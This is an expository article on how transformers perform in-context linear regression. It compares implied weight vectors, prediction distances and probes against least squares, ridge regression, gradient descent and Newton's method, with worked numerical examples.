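# Implied weight vectors and hidden-state probes as evidence about how transformers do in-context linear regression

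## In-context linear regression and the algorithms a transformer might use

In-context learning is prediction from examples in a model's prompt while the model's parameters stay fixed. Transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, can do this for many tasks. For example, given a few pairs of French and English words followed by a new French word, a transformer can translate the new word. In-context linear regression is a simpler case in which the examples are numerical, a linear rule links inputs to outputs, and the rule changes from one prompt to the next.

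According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, linear regression is a useful test case because statisticians have several standard ways of fitting a linear rule, each with a known formula. A researcher can compare a transformer's predictions with those of each procedure, then look for traces of the procedure inside the network. Besides comparing predictions directly, researchers can use implied weights and probes. Implied weights are the linear rule that best reproduces a model's predictions for one fixed set of examples. Probes are small auxiliary models trained to recover an algorithm's intermediate results from the network's internal activations. How much either can show depends on what the candidate algorithms compute and where they differ.

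### The task and the model

*What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras et al., 2022) set the pattern for most later experiments. Each prompt has a new vector w of d weights, drawn from a standard normal distribution. The inputs x₁, x₂, … are drawn the same way, and the labels are yᵢ = w·xᵢ. Some experiments add noise of variance σ² to each label. The prompt alternates inputs and labels and ends with an unlabelled input, called the query. The labelled pairs are the context. During training, the model predicts every label from its input and the pairs before it, so each prompt trains it to predict with no examples, one example, two, and so on. The loss is the squared error.

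Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer with 9.5 million parameters from scratch on 32 million prompts, with d = 20. Memorizing the training weight vectors cannot explain the model's accuracy. They calculated that the best-fitting vector from those 32 million prompts would leave an error of about 0.2 on a new prompt, whereas the model's error after 40 examples was below 0.001. The model must therefore compute its answer from the context.

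A transformer turns each item of the prompt into a vector and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. The vector at one position after a given layer is that position's hidden state. In each layer, attention first moves information between positions. It scores each sending position by the dot product of its "key" vector with a vector from the receiving position, then adds a score-weighted mix of "value" vectors to the receiver's hidden state. Standard attention applies the softmax function to the scores before mixing, which makes them positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention, a simplification popular in theoretical work, omits the softmax. In the models of Garg and colleagues, a position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. After attention, a small feed-forward network transforms each position's hidden state separately. After the last layer, a linear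 map called the readout converts the hidden state at an input's position into a predicted label.

### The candidate algorithms

Let X be the matrix whose rows are the context inputs, and let y be the vector of their labels. The formulas all use two summaries of the context. The moment vector Xᵀy is the sum of each input times its label, and the moment matrix S = XᵀX is the sum of each input times its transpose. Neither depends on the order of the examples.

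**Least squares** chooses the weights with the smallest total squared error on the context. If S is invertible, the answer is

w = S⁻¹Xᵀy.

With fewer examples than dimensions, infinitely many weight vectors fit the context exactly. Least squares usually means choosing the shortest one, w = S†Xᵀy, where S† is the pseudo-inverse of S. Without noise, this recovers the true weights once the context contains d linearly independent inputs. Before that, it recovers only the part of the true weight vector that lies in the span of the inputs.

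**Ridge regression** adds a penalty of λ times the squared length of w, which pulls the weights towards zero:

w = (S + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy.

The **posterior mean** is the Bayesian estimate, which averages all possible weight vectors in proportion to their probability given the context. If the true weights come from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance τ², and the noise is normal with variance σ², the posterior mean is exactly ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ². It becomes least squares as the noise shrinks to zero. Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers as Statisticians*, write the same estimator with λ = dσ²/N, because their prior variance is 1/d and they divide the squared error by the number of examples N.

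The posterior mean's predictions minimise expected squared error, which is also the training objective. Any model with enough capacity and training should therefore predict like ridge regression with λ = σ²/τ², however it computes its predictions internally. A close match to that predictor is good evidence that training succeeded, but much weaker evidence about the steps the model takes.

**Gradient descent** starts from w₀ = 0 and moves repeatedly against the slope of the error. For half the squared error and a step size η, the update is

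wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + η(Xᵀy − Swₖ).

The first step gives ηXᵀy, the moment vector times a constant. With a small enough step size, the sequence converges to the shortest least-squares solution. The number of steps to converge grows in proportion to the condition number of S, which is the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue. This ratio is high when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others.

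**Iterative Newton** refines an estimate M of the inverse of S and multiplies it by the moment vector:

M₀ = αS, Mₖ₊₁ = 2Mₖ − MₖSMₖ, wₖ = MₖXᵀy.

The matrix I − SMₖ measures how far Mₖ is from a true inverse. Each iteration squares this matrix, so errors shrink quickly once they are small. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) note in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that the number of iterations grows only with the logarithm of the condition number. The starting constant α must be positive and strictly less than 2 divided by the square of S's largest eigenvalue. Their definition sets α equal to that limit, at which the method stalls in one direction. The difference in speed also appears in the formula for w, where each step of gradient descent raises the highest power of S by one, while each Newton iteration roughly doubles it. For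 example, M₁ is already 2αS − α²S³.

### A context with two examples

Take the inputs (1,0) and (1,1) with labels 1 and 3. Then S = [[2,1],[1,1]] and Xᵀy = (4,3).

| Method | Quantities in the formula | Weights | Prediction for (1,0) | Prediction for (0,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | Xᵀy, S, S⁻¹ | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 1 | Xᵀy, S, (S + I)⁻¹ | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| One gradient step, η = 0.25 | Xᵀy | (1, 0.75) | 1 | 0.75 |

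The ridge row is also the posterior mean when the noise variance equals the prior variance. All three methods predict 1 on the query (1,0), so that query alone could not distinguish them. On (0,1) they predict 2, 1 and 0.75.

More gradient steps bring the third row closer to the first. Gradient descent gives (1.3125, 1.0625) after two steps and comes within 0.01 of (1, 2) after 48. Iterative Newton with α = 0.2 gives (1.36, 0.92) after one iteration and gets equally close after eight. S has a mild condition number here, about 7.

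### Function and procedure

For a fixed context, a trained transformer is a function of the query. It can therefore also be seen as a function that maps each context to a predictor. "Least squares" and "ridge regression" name functions of this second kind. They specify which predictor results from a context, but not the algorithm used to compute it.

Several algorithms can make the same predictions as the ridge solution (1, 1) in the example. A program could form S + I, invert it and multiply by the moment vector. It could instead process the examples one at a time with the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse matrix when a single example arrives. Its weights would then be (0.5, 0) after the first example and (1, 1) after the second. Gradient descent on the penalised error, with step size 0.25, passes through (1, 0.75) and (1.0625, 0.875) as it converges to (1, 1). Ridge regression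 can also make predictions without computing a weight vector. It can give each example a coefficient, the corresponding entry of (XXᵀ + λI)⁻¹y, and predict the sum of each coefficient times the dot product of that example's input with the query. The coefficients here are 0 and 1. The predictions match those of the weights (1, 1) for every query, but the calculation forms neither the moment vector nor the moment matrix.

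Saying that a model predicts like ridge regression is different from saying that it carries out particular steps. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, distinguish these claims using terms from the vision scientist David Marr. They place comparisons of predictions at the computational level, and questions about how the model reaches those predictions and what it computes along the way at the algorithmic level. At the algorithmic level, they look for two quantities in the hidden states, the moment vector and the least-squares weights.

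Even the claim that a transformer and a known algorithm compute the same function rests on a sample of inputs. An explainer on ICLR Blogposts points out that an empirical proof of equivalence would have to check the outputs for all possible test inputs. Experiments check thousands, usually from the training distribution, and two predictors that agree on those may differ on others.

Networks can also compute the same function by different procedures in tasks other than regression. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, trained 30 recurrent networks to track whether a binary sequence contains an odd or even number of ones. All 30 were perfectly accurate, but the smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*,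 studied very small networks trained on logical functions, for which they could enumerate every candidate explanation. They found that several incompatible algorithms could pass the standard causal tests perfectly for a single network. Examining a network's internals therefore narrows the possible explanations but may not leave only one.

### What transformers can represent

Several groups have written down explicit parameters with which a transformer performs one or another of these algorithms, so we can't rule those candidates out by arguing that a transformer is unable to implement them.

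Akyürek and colleagues build their constructions from four operations that a single layer can perform: copying entries between positions, multiplying matrices, dividing, and taking linear combinations. Their Theorem 1 gives a transformer that makes one gradient step on one example, with a constant number of layers and a hidden state whose size grows in proportion to d. Their Theorem 2 gives one that makes a single Sherman–Morrison update, also with a constant number of layers but with a hidden state that grows as d². In the two-example context, this second transformer would perform the first update, which gives (0.5, 0). Running either algorithm in full requires stacking more groups of layers, since each theorem covers only one step on one example.

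von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, found a much simpler construction, in which one layer of linear attention makes a gradient step on the whole context. It changes the labels and leaves the weights implicit. In the running example the labels 1 and 3 become 0 and 1.25, which are the errors that remain after the step. The prediction for a query comes from the dot products of the query with each context input, multiplied by the labels, summed and scaled: for (0,1) that is 0.25 × (1×0 + 3×1) = 0.75. The weights (1, 0.75) describe the result correctly, but no hidden state has to contain them.

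Bai and colleagues prove in their Theorem 4 that a transformer can approximate ridge regression, including least squares as the case λ = 0, to any chosen precision. The guarantee holds for contexts with a bounded solution and a bounded condition number. The number of layers grows in proportion to the bound on the condition number, because the layers perform gradient descent. Their Theorem 13 gives the layer count as L + 1 for L steps. In the ridge construction, the second-to-last layer holds the weight vector at every position. Fu and colleagues show in their Theorem 5.1 that k + 8 layers suffice for k iterations of Newton's method, with a hidden state whose size is proportional to d. Three of the extra layers set up M₀ and five produce the prediction. The hidden state at each example holds the product Mₖxⱼ rather than the matrix Mₖ. The later layers multiply these products by the labels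 and add them up, so the moment vector never appears separately, although the textbook formula contains it. Both proofs replace softmax with a simpler function, so they apply to close variants of the models used in most experiments.

Networks that run the same algorithm can store different quantities in their hidden states. The network of Bai and colleagues and that of von Oswald and colleagues both run gradient descent, but a search for the weight vector would succeed in the first and could fail in the second.

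The constructions also don't show which of these algorithms, if any, training finds. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) answers this in theory for one very restricted case, proving that the optimal solution for a single layer of linear attention is one gradient step. There is no comparable theorem here for deeper models. Von Oswald and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether training ever arrives at the construction by Akyürek and colleagues. Four years later, *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer* (Hagiwara, 2026) still described the general question as unresolved.

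Hagiwara constructed a two-layer transformer that fits a straight line by the exact least-squares formula. It does the division using layer normalisation, which rescales a vector by its standard deviation. He then trained ten networks of the same shape to output the least-squares prediction. Nine came very close, with average squared errors of about 0.0003 or less. The rescaling closely tracked the formula's divisor in only two of the ten, with correlations of 0.97 and 0.99. In the other eight, the correlation ranged from 0.22 to 0.82.

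## How implied weights are fitted and what they add to predictions

A researcher can compute a transformer's implied weights from its predictions alone, without examining the network's internals or assuming that any hidden state holds a weight vector. The predictions don't have to be linear in the query, because the fit finds the linear rule closest to them.

### Fitting the weights

The procedure comes from Akyürek and colleagues, and later groups use it with small changes.

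1. Fix one context.
2. Draw T new queries, without labels.
3. Append each query in turn to the same context and record the model's prediction.
4. Find the weight vector w that minimises the sum of squared differences between w·x and the recorded predictions. If the rows of a matrix Q are the queries and p is the vector of predictions, the answer is w = (QᵀQ)⁻¹Qᵀp.
5. Repeat with new contexts. Each context has its own linear rule, so compare two predictors' weights within each context and average the comparisons afterwards.

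In a model like the one used by Fu and colleagues, no position receives information from later ones, so the hidden states of the context are the same for all T queries and only the computation at the final position changes.

Step 4 applies least squares to the model's predictions, not to the labels in the context, so it does not bias the result towards concluding that the model itself uses least squares. In the two-example context, ridge regression predicts 1 for both (1,0) and (0,1). Fitting those two predictions gives the ridge weights, (1, 1), whereas least squares on the labels gives (1, 2).

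If the predictions are exactly linear in the query, any d linearly independent queries determine the weights. Otherwise the fitted weights depend on the number of queries, T. If the queries are standard normal and the non-linear part of the predictions behaves like independent noise with mean square ρ², the expected squared distance between the fitted vector and the best linear fit is ρ²d/(T − d − 1). *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism* (Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal, 2023) used T = 2d. Its main experiment had d = 10, for which the formula gives 1.11ρ², slightly more than the mean square of the non-linear part. With 1,000 queries it would give about 0.01ρ². Fu and colleagues make T much larger than d and draw the queries from the same normal distribution as the context inputs.

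A fit to 2d queries also absorbs about half of any noise-like non-linear part of the model's predictions, so its residuals make the model look more linear than it is. Measuring the residuals on queries not used in the fit avoids this.

With one-dimensional inputs, a graph can serve the same purpose. Hagiwara held the context fixed, moved the query across 100 points, and compared the curve of outputs with the least-squares line.

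### Distances and angles

Prediction distance is the mean squared difference between two predictors' outputs. Akyürek and colleagues call it the squared prediction difference (SPD). For two algorithms A and B it is

SPD(A, B) = E[(A(D)(x) − B(D)(x))²],

where D is a random context, x is a random query, and A(D) is the predictor that A produces from D. One query per context is enough to estimate it, provided there are many contexts.

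Implied-weight distance, their implicit linear weight difference (ILWD), is the mean squared distance between the two fitted vectors:

ILWD(A, B) = E[‖w_A − w_B‖²].

The mean is over contexts and over the queries used in the fit. For an algorithm whose predictions are linear by design, such as ridge regression, Akyürek and colleagues use the actual weights instead of fitted ones, so any fitting error comes from fitting the transformer's weights.

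Fu and colleagues use cosine similarity instead, which is the dot product of two weight vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way. They compute it for every context length from one example to n and average the results. They chose it because errors are usually small while the directions of the weights are meaningful, and they report the same observations with Euclidean distance.

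They also use a measure that doesn't require fitting weights. They run two algorithms on the same sequence, collect each algorithm's errors on successive examples into a vector, and take the cosine of the two vectors. When both algorithms are nearly right, the distance between their predictions is close to zero even if the algorithms differ, but their error vectors can still point in different directions. Unlike the other measures, this one requires the true labels.

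In the two-example context, least squares, ridge regression and one gradient step give the weights (1, 2), (1, 1) and (1, 0.75). The squared distance between any two vectors u and v splits into a part due to length and a part due to direction:

‖u − v‖² = (‖u‖ − ‖v‖)² + 2‖u‖‖v‖(1 − cosine).

| Pair | Squared distance | Due to length | Due to direction | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares and ridge | 1 | 0.675 | 0.325 | 0.949 |
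| Least squares and one gradient step | 1.5625 | 0.972 | 0.590 | 0.894 |
| Ridge and one gradient step | 0.0625 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.990 |

Least squares and ridge regression predict 2 and 1 for the query (0,1), even though the cosine between their weight vectors is 0.949. The cosine does not measure length, which accounts for about two thirds of the squared distance between the vectors. This omission is serious when ridge regression is a candidate, because its penalty is meant to shorten the weight vector.

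With a single example in the context, the cosine cannot separate these candidates at all. Let the example be x₁ with label y₁. The weights are then

- least squares: y₁x₁ / ‖x₁‖²
- ridge regression: y₁x₁ / (‖x₁‖² + λ)
- k gradient steps: [1 − (1 − η‖x₁‖²)ᵏ] y₁x₁ / ‖x₁‖²

After one example, the candidate methods' weight vectors all lie along x₁, and with a small enough step size they all point the same way. In the running context, the first example is (1,0) with label 1, and the three methods give (1, 0), (0.5, 0) and, for one step of gradient descent, (0.25, 0). The cosine between any two of these vectors is 1, but the squared distance is 0.25 between the first and second, 0.5625 between the first and third, and 0.0625 between the second and third. A transformer's implied weights therefore have the same cosine with all three candidates at this point, so only their length can favour one candidate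 over another.

The same happens with several examples if their inputs are orthogonal and have equal length, because the moment matrix S then multiplies every vector in their span by the same number. A few random inputs in many dimensions nearly meet this condition. Short contexts therefore make it hard to tell these algorithms apart by the direction of their weight vectors, and an average over all context lengths includes these short contexts.

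### Splitting the prediction distance

How much the fit adds to a comparison of predictions is a matter of elementary algebra. Take two predictors, f and g, under one context. Let u and v be their implied weights, fitted with unlimited queries, and write

f(x) = u·x + r(x) and g(x) = v·x + q(x).

The functions r and q are the remainders, the parts of the predictions that no linear rule captures. Suppose that the queries have mean zero and covariance matrix Σ. Because u minimises the squared error, r is uncorrelated with every coordinate of the query. If it were correlated with one, a small change to u would reduce the error further. The same holds for v and q. The cross term therefore vanishes when we expand the squared difference between f and g, which leaves

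E[(f(x) − g(x))²] = (u − v)ᵀΣ(u − v) + E[(r(x) − q(x))²].

Averaging the left-hand side over contexts gives the prediction distance (SPD). If both predictors are exactly linear and Σ is the identity matrix, the right-hand side reduces to ‖u − v‖², whose average is the implied-weight distance (ILWD), so the two distances are equal. So with standard normal inputs and a nearly linear model, a small ILWD is not additional evidence beyond a small SPD.

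Panwar and colleagues extracted implied weights to get stronger evidence than their error curves provided. Implied weights are stronger evidence than errors because they can distinguish predictors that have the same error. If the true weights are (1, 2), for example, predictors with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) both have a mean squared error of 1 on standard normal queries, but the squared distance between their weights is 2. However, the mean squared difference between their predictions on those queries is also 2, and a researcher can measure that without fitting weights.

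All the candidate algorithms are linear in the query once the context is fixed, so their remainder q is zero. With Σ = I and enough queries, the SPD between a transformer and a candidate exceeds the ILWD by exactly the mean square of the transformer's remainder. This excess is the same for every candidate, so the two measures rank the candidates in the same order. With only 2d queries, fitting error can add about as much to the ILWD as the remainder adds to the SPD. The two measures may then be nearly equal even though the transformer is not linear in the query.

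### What the vector shows

The fit gives d numbers for each context, while the prediction distance is a single number. In the running example, the three weight vectors have the same first component, so they differ only in the second. With fewer examples than dimensions, a researcher can also check whether the implied weights lie in the span of the context inputs. Least squares, ridge regression, gradient descent from zero and iterative Newton all produce weights in that span, so a large component outside it would be evidence against all four.

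Panwar and colleagues plotted the implied weights of transformers trained on two tasks, using one test function from each. In the first task, only three of the 20 true weights were non-zero, and in the second, every weight was either +1 or −1. Once the context held more than ten examples, the non-zero positions were recognisable in the first task and the weights began to look like +1s and −1s in the second. Least squares would not usually produce either pattern from 11 examples, because it misses any part of the true weight vector outside the span of the inputs. The plots illustrate only one function per task, but they show structure that a distance between weight vectors would hide.

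They used a similar method for rules built from sine and cosine waves, which are linear in the waves but not in the input. They fixed a context, recorded the transformer's predictions across a range of inputs, and applied a discrete Fourier transform, which gives the strength of each frequency in the predicted function. With two examples in the context, a transformer trained on a single family of functions used all the frequencies about equally. One trained on a mixture of families favoured low frequencies, which were more common in its training data.

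### The non-linear remainder

R², the share of the predictions' mean square that the linear fit accounts for, measures the size of the remainder. For predictions with mean zero,

R² = 1 − E[r(x)²] / E[f(x)²].

Akyürek and colleagues calculated it for their transformer. In short contexts the model becomes linear only gradually, and they concluded from this that the functions it can produce are not purely linear.

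On a linear task, a non-linear remainder always means that the model departs from the best possible predictor, not just from the standard algorithms, though the departure may be small. For any prior over linear rules, the posterior mean prediction is the dot product of the query and the posterior mean weight vector, so it is linear in the query. This is true even when the prior is not normal and the mean weights have no simple formula.

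Implied weights can match a candidate exactly while a remainder is present. Take the least-squares weights (1, 2) and add a cubic term:

f(x) = x₁ + 2x₂ + 0.1(x₁³ − 3x₁),

where x₁ and x₂ are now the two coordinates of the query. For standard normal queries the cubic term is uncorrelated with both coordinates, so the implied weights are still exactly (1, 2). The implied-weight distance from least squares is zero, the prediction distance is 0.06, and R² is 0.988. On typical queries the two predictors are close. On the unusual query (4,0), however, least squares predicts 4 and f predicts 9.2.

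The implied weights of a non-linear predictor also depend on which queries the researcher draws. If the standard deviation of the queries is 2 instead of 1, the same function f has implied weights (1.9, 2). The weights of an exactly linear predictor would not change. Refitting with wider or narrower queries therefore checks whether the implied weights describe the model in general or only its behaviour on one distribution.

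### Directions that queries rarely visit

When Σ is not the identity matrix, SPD and ILWD can give different values for the same weight error. In one experiment, Fu and colleagues gave the inputs a variance of 100 in half of the directions and 1 in the other half. A weight error of 0.1 adds 1 to SPD along a high-variance direction but only 0.01 along a low-variance one. In either direction, it adds 0.01 to ILWD.

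Methods with different weights can make similar predictions when the queries vary little in the coordinates where those weights differ. In the running example, the three methods differ only in their second weight. If the variance of the queries' second coordinate drops from 1 to 0.01 while that of the first stays at 1, the prediction distances between the methods fall from 1, 1.5625 and 0.0625 to 0.01, 0.0156 and 0.0006, but the distances between their weights do not change.

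Gradient descent converges slowest in the directions where the context inputs vary least, so if it stops early, it differs most from least squares in those directions. If the queries have the same distribution as the context inputs, the prediction distance gives those directions the least weight, which makes the two algorithms harder to tell apart by their predictions.

The weights in low-variance directions are also the hardest to measure when the model has a non-linear remainder. If the remainder behaves like noise, the variance of a fitted weight is inversely proportional to the variance of the queries in its direction. For the inputs Fu and colleagues used, the variance of the fitted weights would be 100 times larger in the low-variance directions than in the high-variance ones. Using more queries reduces the problem. Drawing queries that vary equally in all directions also helps, but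 such queries may be unlike the training queries, and the network's predictions may follow a different rule on them.

### Implied weights as average sensitivity

von Oswald and colleagues obtain weights by differentiation instead of fitting. They compute the model's sensitivity, which is the gradient of its prediction with respect to the query. To compare a trained layer of linear attention with one gradient-descent step, they report the cosine between the two sensitivities, the Euclidean distance between them, and the difference in predictions, each averaged over 10,000 test tasks. In their set-up the layer's prediction is linear in the query. Its gradient is therefore the same at every query and equals the weight vector, so one gradient gives the same answer as a complete fit.

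For a non-linear model the gradient changes from query to query. Stein's lemma, a standard result about the normal distribution, connects these gradients with the fit. If x is normal with mean zero and covariance Σ, and f is smooth enough for the averages to exist, then

E[x f(x)] = Σ E[∇f(x)].

With unlimited queries, the formula in step 4 of the fitting procedure becomes u = Σ⁻¹E[x f(x)]. Substituting the lemma gives

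u = E[∇f(x)].

For normally distributed queries, the implied weights are the average sensitivity. In one dimension with unit variance, the lemma is integration by parts, because the derivative of the normal density at x is −x times the density. In the cubic example, the first component of the gradient is 1 + 0.3(x₁² − 1), which averages 1, and the second is always 2, so the average gradient is (1, 2), which equals the implied weights.

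The average distance between two models' sensitivities still differs from the distance between their implied weights, because it also includes the variation of the gradients around their averages. Between the cubic predictor and least squares, the mean squared distance between sensitivities is 0.18, while the prediction distance is 0.06 and the implied-weight distance is 0. Sensitivities can therefore reveal non-linearity that averages out in the fitted weights.

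The identity is exact only for normal queries, and von Oswald and colleagues drew theirs uniformly between −1 and 1. With uniform queries, each implied weight is an average of the corresponding sensitivity, weighted by 1.5(1 − x²), which gives more weight to queries near zero in that coordinate. The weighting makes no difference for their linear layer. For non-linear models, they note that predictions and gradients cover only the first two terms of a Taylor approximation. They also warn that models which agree on all these measures could still run different algorithms.

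### Context as a change of parameters

Implied weights are different from the implicit weight updates in Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, which are changes to a layer's own parameters. Let A(x) be the attention output at the query without the context, A(C, x) the output with it, and W the first matrix of the feed-forward network that follows. If A(x) is not zero, adding

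ΔW = W(A(C, x) − A(x)) A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

to W reproduces the effect of the context, because (W + ΔW)A(x) = W A(C, x). Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend this identity to all positions in the prompt, to later layers and to networks with layer normalisation.

The identity holds for any prompt and even for an untrained network, so it does not by itself identify a regression algorithm. Dherin and colleagues also write the successive updates as steps of gradient descent, but they point out that any sequence of additive updates can be written this way. ΔW also generally changes with the query, whereas the implied weights are a single vector for the whole context.

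## Implied weights of trained transformers compared with known estimators

### Least squares on noiseless data

Akyürek and colleagues compared implied weights on noiseless regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs. They drew the inputs and the true weights from standard normal distributions and trained each transformer for 500,000 steps on contexts of 40 pairs. After trying a range of sizes, they kept the transformer with the lowest validation loss, which had 16 layers, a hidden size of 512 and four attention heads per layer.

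The candidates were least squares, ridge regression, one step of gradient descent on the whole context, and one pass of stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example. There were also two versions of nearest neighbours, which average the labels of the three context inputs closest to the query, either equally or with more weight on closer inputs.

They divided both the prediction distance (SPD) and the implied-weight distance (ILWD) by 8, the number of dimensions. On this scale, the labels have a variance of 1. For almost every context length, the transformer was within 0.01 of least squares on both measures. The other methods matched the transformer considerably less well, especially nearest neighbours.

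A predictor that always outputs zero provides a baseline for judging how strict the 0.01 threshold is. With k < 8 examples, the squared length of the least-squares weights averages k, so the zero predictor's distance from least squares is k/8. After one example, this distance is 0.125, more than 12 times the threshold.

Only contexts with one to seven examples give much evidence about the transformer's method, because from eight examples onwards any accurate model has to match least squares. In the shorter contexts, the transformer's implied weights were close to the shortest of the many weight vectors that fit the examples. Akyürek and colleagues suggest that this is because the shortest vector is also the posterior mean when the true weights come from a normal distribution centred on zero.

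With standard normal queries, comparing implied weights adds little here to comparing predictions, except for nearest neighbours, whose predictions are not linear in the query. The poor match between nearest neighbours and the transformer on squared prediction difference (SPD) could have come entirely from the non-linear part of nearest neighbours. But the match was also poor on implicit linear weight difference (ILWD), so even the linear rule closest to nearest neighbours was a poor match for the transformer.

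### The part that is not linear

The function this transformer computes becomes linear only gradually as the context grows, so in short contexts its implied weights are only the closest linear approximation to that function.

Least squares has no remainder, so the transformer's remainder cannot exceed the distance between its predictions and those of least squares. Where that distance is at most 0.01 after dividing by the 8 dimensions, it is at most 0.08 before dividing. After k examples, the least-squares predictions have a mean square of k, so in those cases R² averaged over contexts must be at least 1 − 0.08/k, which is 0.92 after one example, 0.96 after two and 0.99 after seven.

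R² can also rise without the remainder shrinking, because the predictions get larger. A remainder with a constant mean square of 0.05 would give an R² of about 0.95 after one example and 0.993 after seven.

The remainder could come from an imprecise version of least squares, since softmax and the feed-forward networks are non-linear and can only approximate some of the required arithmetic. It could also come from a different method whose predictions are close to those of least squares. R² does not distinguish between these explanations.

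### A prior with two components

Least squares is also the posterior mean on that task, so a match can't show whether a transformer has learned a textbook method or adapted to the distribution of its training tasks. Panwar and colleagues distinguished between these two explanations by changing that distribution.

In their main experiment the inputs had ten dimensions. The first true weight was +3 in half of the tasks and −3 in the other half, and the other nine weights were standard normal. The posterior mean for this mixture is

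w = β₁w₁ + β₂w₂,

where w₁ and w₂ are the posterior means for the two halves, and β₁ and β₂ are the probabilities of each half given the context. The first entry of w₁ is always 3 and the first entry of w₂ is always −3, so the first entry of w is 3(β₁ − β₂). After one example with first coordinate x₁ and label y, Bayes' rule gives

first weight = 3 tanh(3x₁y / s²),

where s² is the sum of the squares of the other nine coordinates. If x₁ = 1, s² = 9 and y = 3, the estimate is 2.28. If y = 0, the example favours neither half and the estimate stays at 0. Least squares ignores the prior and would give 0.3 and 0.

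The transformer's errors nearly matched those of the mixture's posterior mean. Its implied weights were nearly identical to the posterior mean weights at every context length. With no examples, the first implied weight was about 0. As the context grew, it moved towards 3 or −3, depending on which half of the mixture the task came from.

Panwar and colleagues then built contexts in which the first coordinate of every input was zero, so the labels contained no information about the first weight. The implied first weight stayed near 0 regardless of the number of examples. They also trained a transformer on an unequal mixture, with two thirds of the tasks at +3 and one third at −3. Its implied first weight on these contexts was about 1, which is the prior average, 3 × 2/3 − 3 × 1/3.

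These values count against the explanation that transformers handle several kinds of task by first recognising the task and then solving it. A transformer that chose the likelier half and then solved the problem would have a first weight of 3 or −3 in every context. When the posterior mean of that weight is 0, either choice would add 9 to the squared distance, but the measured distances were close to zero. An average weight of 0 over many contexts would not be enough to rule out such choices, since 3 and −3 could cancel. The weights are still consistent with a softer version of the explanation, in which the network works out both solutions separately and mixes them in the right proportions.

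The near-zero distances are also indirect evidence that this transformer's predictions were almost linear in the query. The implied weights were fitted to only 20 queries, so a sizeable, noise-like nonlinear remainder in the predictions would have moved them away from the posterior mean.

### Other distributions of weights

Panwar and colleagues trained separate transformers on four more distributions of true weights. For each distribution, they chose an estimator that exploits the structure of the weights. They used known recovery bounds as the reference for how many examples each estimator needs.

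| True weights | Dimensions | Estimator: among weights that fit the context, choose those with the smallest | Examples needed to recover the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed: normal, with variances proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9, … | 20 | wᵀΣ⁻¹w, where Σ is the covariance of the prior | 20 |
| Sparse: three non-zero weights | 20 | Sum of absolute values (approximated by the Lasso) | About 15 |
| Sign: every weight +1 or −1 | 20 | Largest absolute value | 10 |
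| Low-rank: a 10 × 10 matrix of rank 1, written as a vector | 100 | Nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values | 57 |

The Lasso is regression with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights, which sets many of them to zero. Panwar and colleagues tuned its penalty on separate data.

The skewed task is the cleanest test, because its estimator is exactly the posterior mean. For example, if two dimensions have prior variances of 1 and 1/4 and the context is a single input (1,1) with label 1, least squares gives the weights (0.5, 0.5). The posterior mean is (0.8, 0.2), because a large first weight is more likely than a large second one. For the query (1,−1), these weights predict 0 and 0.6, respectively. None of the standard algorithms can produce (0.8, 0.2), because it is outside the span of the input. The distance between the transformer's implied weights and the posterior mean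 was close to zero at all context lengths. The unmodified standard algorithms therefore cannot explain its predictions, although a version that first rescales the inputs by the prior variances could.

On the other three tasks, the implied weights were close to least squares in short contexts and agreed with the specialised estimator once there were enough examples. The early agreement is weak evidence because, as Panwar and colleagues suggest, both vectors may be near zero at that stage. With two examples in 20 dimensions, the least-squares vector has on average only a tenth of the squared length of the true vector.

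The later agreement is also less conclusive than on the skewed task, because the specialised estimators are not the posterior mean, and Panwar and colleagues do not establish how close the estimators are to it. On the low-rank task, the transformer had lower errors than the nuclear-norm estimator, so their weights must have differed in at least some contexts. For smaller versions of the sign and low-rank tasks, with 8 and 16 dimensions, the researchers approximated the posterior mean by random sampling. The transformers' errors closely matched those of this approximation and were sometimes slightly lower. The researchers attribute the lower errors to inaccuracy in the sampling.

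Transformers trained on mixtures of these tasks gave similar results. One trained on tasks with normal and sparse weights had implied weights close to least squares when the context came from a normal task, and close to the Lasso when it came from a sparse one. But the first attempts to train on this mixture failed, and the transformer predicted like least squares on both tasks. The labels had a variance of 20 on the normal task but only 3 on the sparse one, so errors on normal tasks dominated the training loss. Training worked after Panwar and colleagues rescaled the labels to equal variance, and also when they instead made 87% of the tasks sparse, which balances the two contributions to the loss almost exactly (0.87 × 3 ≈ 0.13 × 20). A transformer's estimator can therefore depend on the scale of its training labels as well as on its training tasks.

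### From weights to frequencies

Panwar and colleagues applied the Fourier version of the method to functions of a single number x between −5 and 5. Each function was a constant plus sine and cosine waves of frequencies 1 to 10, with 21 random coefficients in total.

A transformer trained on this family was tested on functions whose highest frequency was 4. The ten frequencies started out about equally strong, but after 21 examples, one per coefficient, those above 4 had almost disappeared. Least squares on the same waves, which is the posterior mean for this family, gave the same pattern.

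A second transformer was trained on a mixture of ten function families, the first containing only frequency 1, the second frequencies 1 and 2, and so on up to 10. It favored low frequencies only in short contexts, and recovered the correct ones when it had enough examples. Its error curve lay between those of two least-squares baselines, one given the function's highest frequency and one that always used all ten. The Fourier coefficients show directly which frequencies the transformer favored, whereas the error curve shows only that it did better in short contexts than a method with no preference among frequencies.

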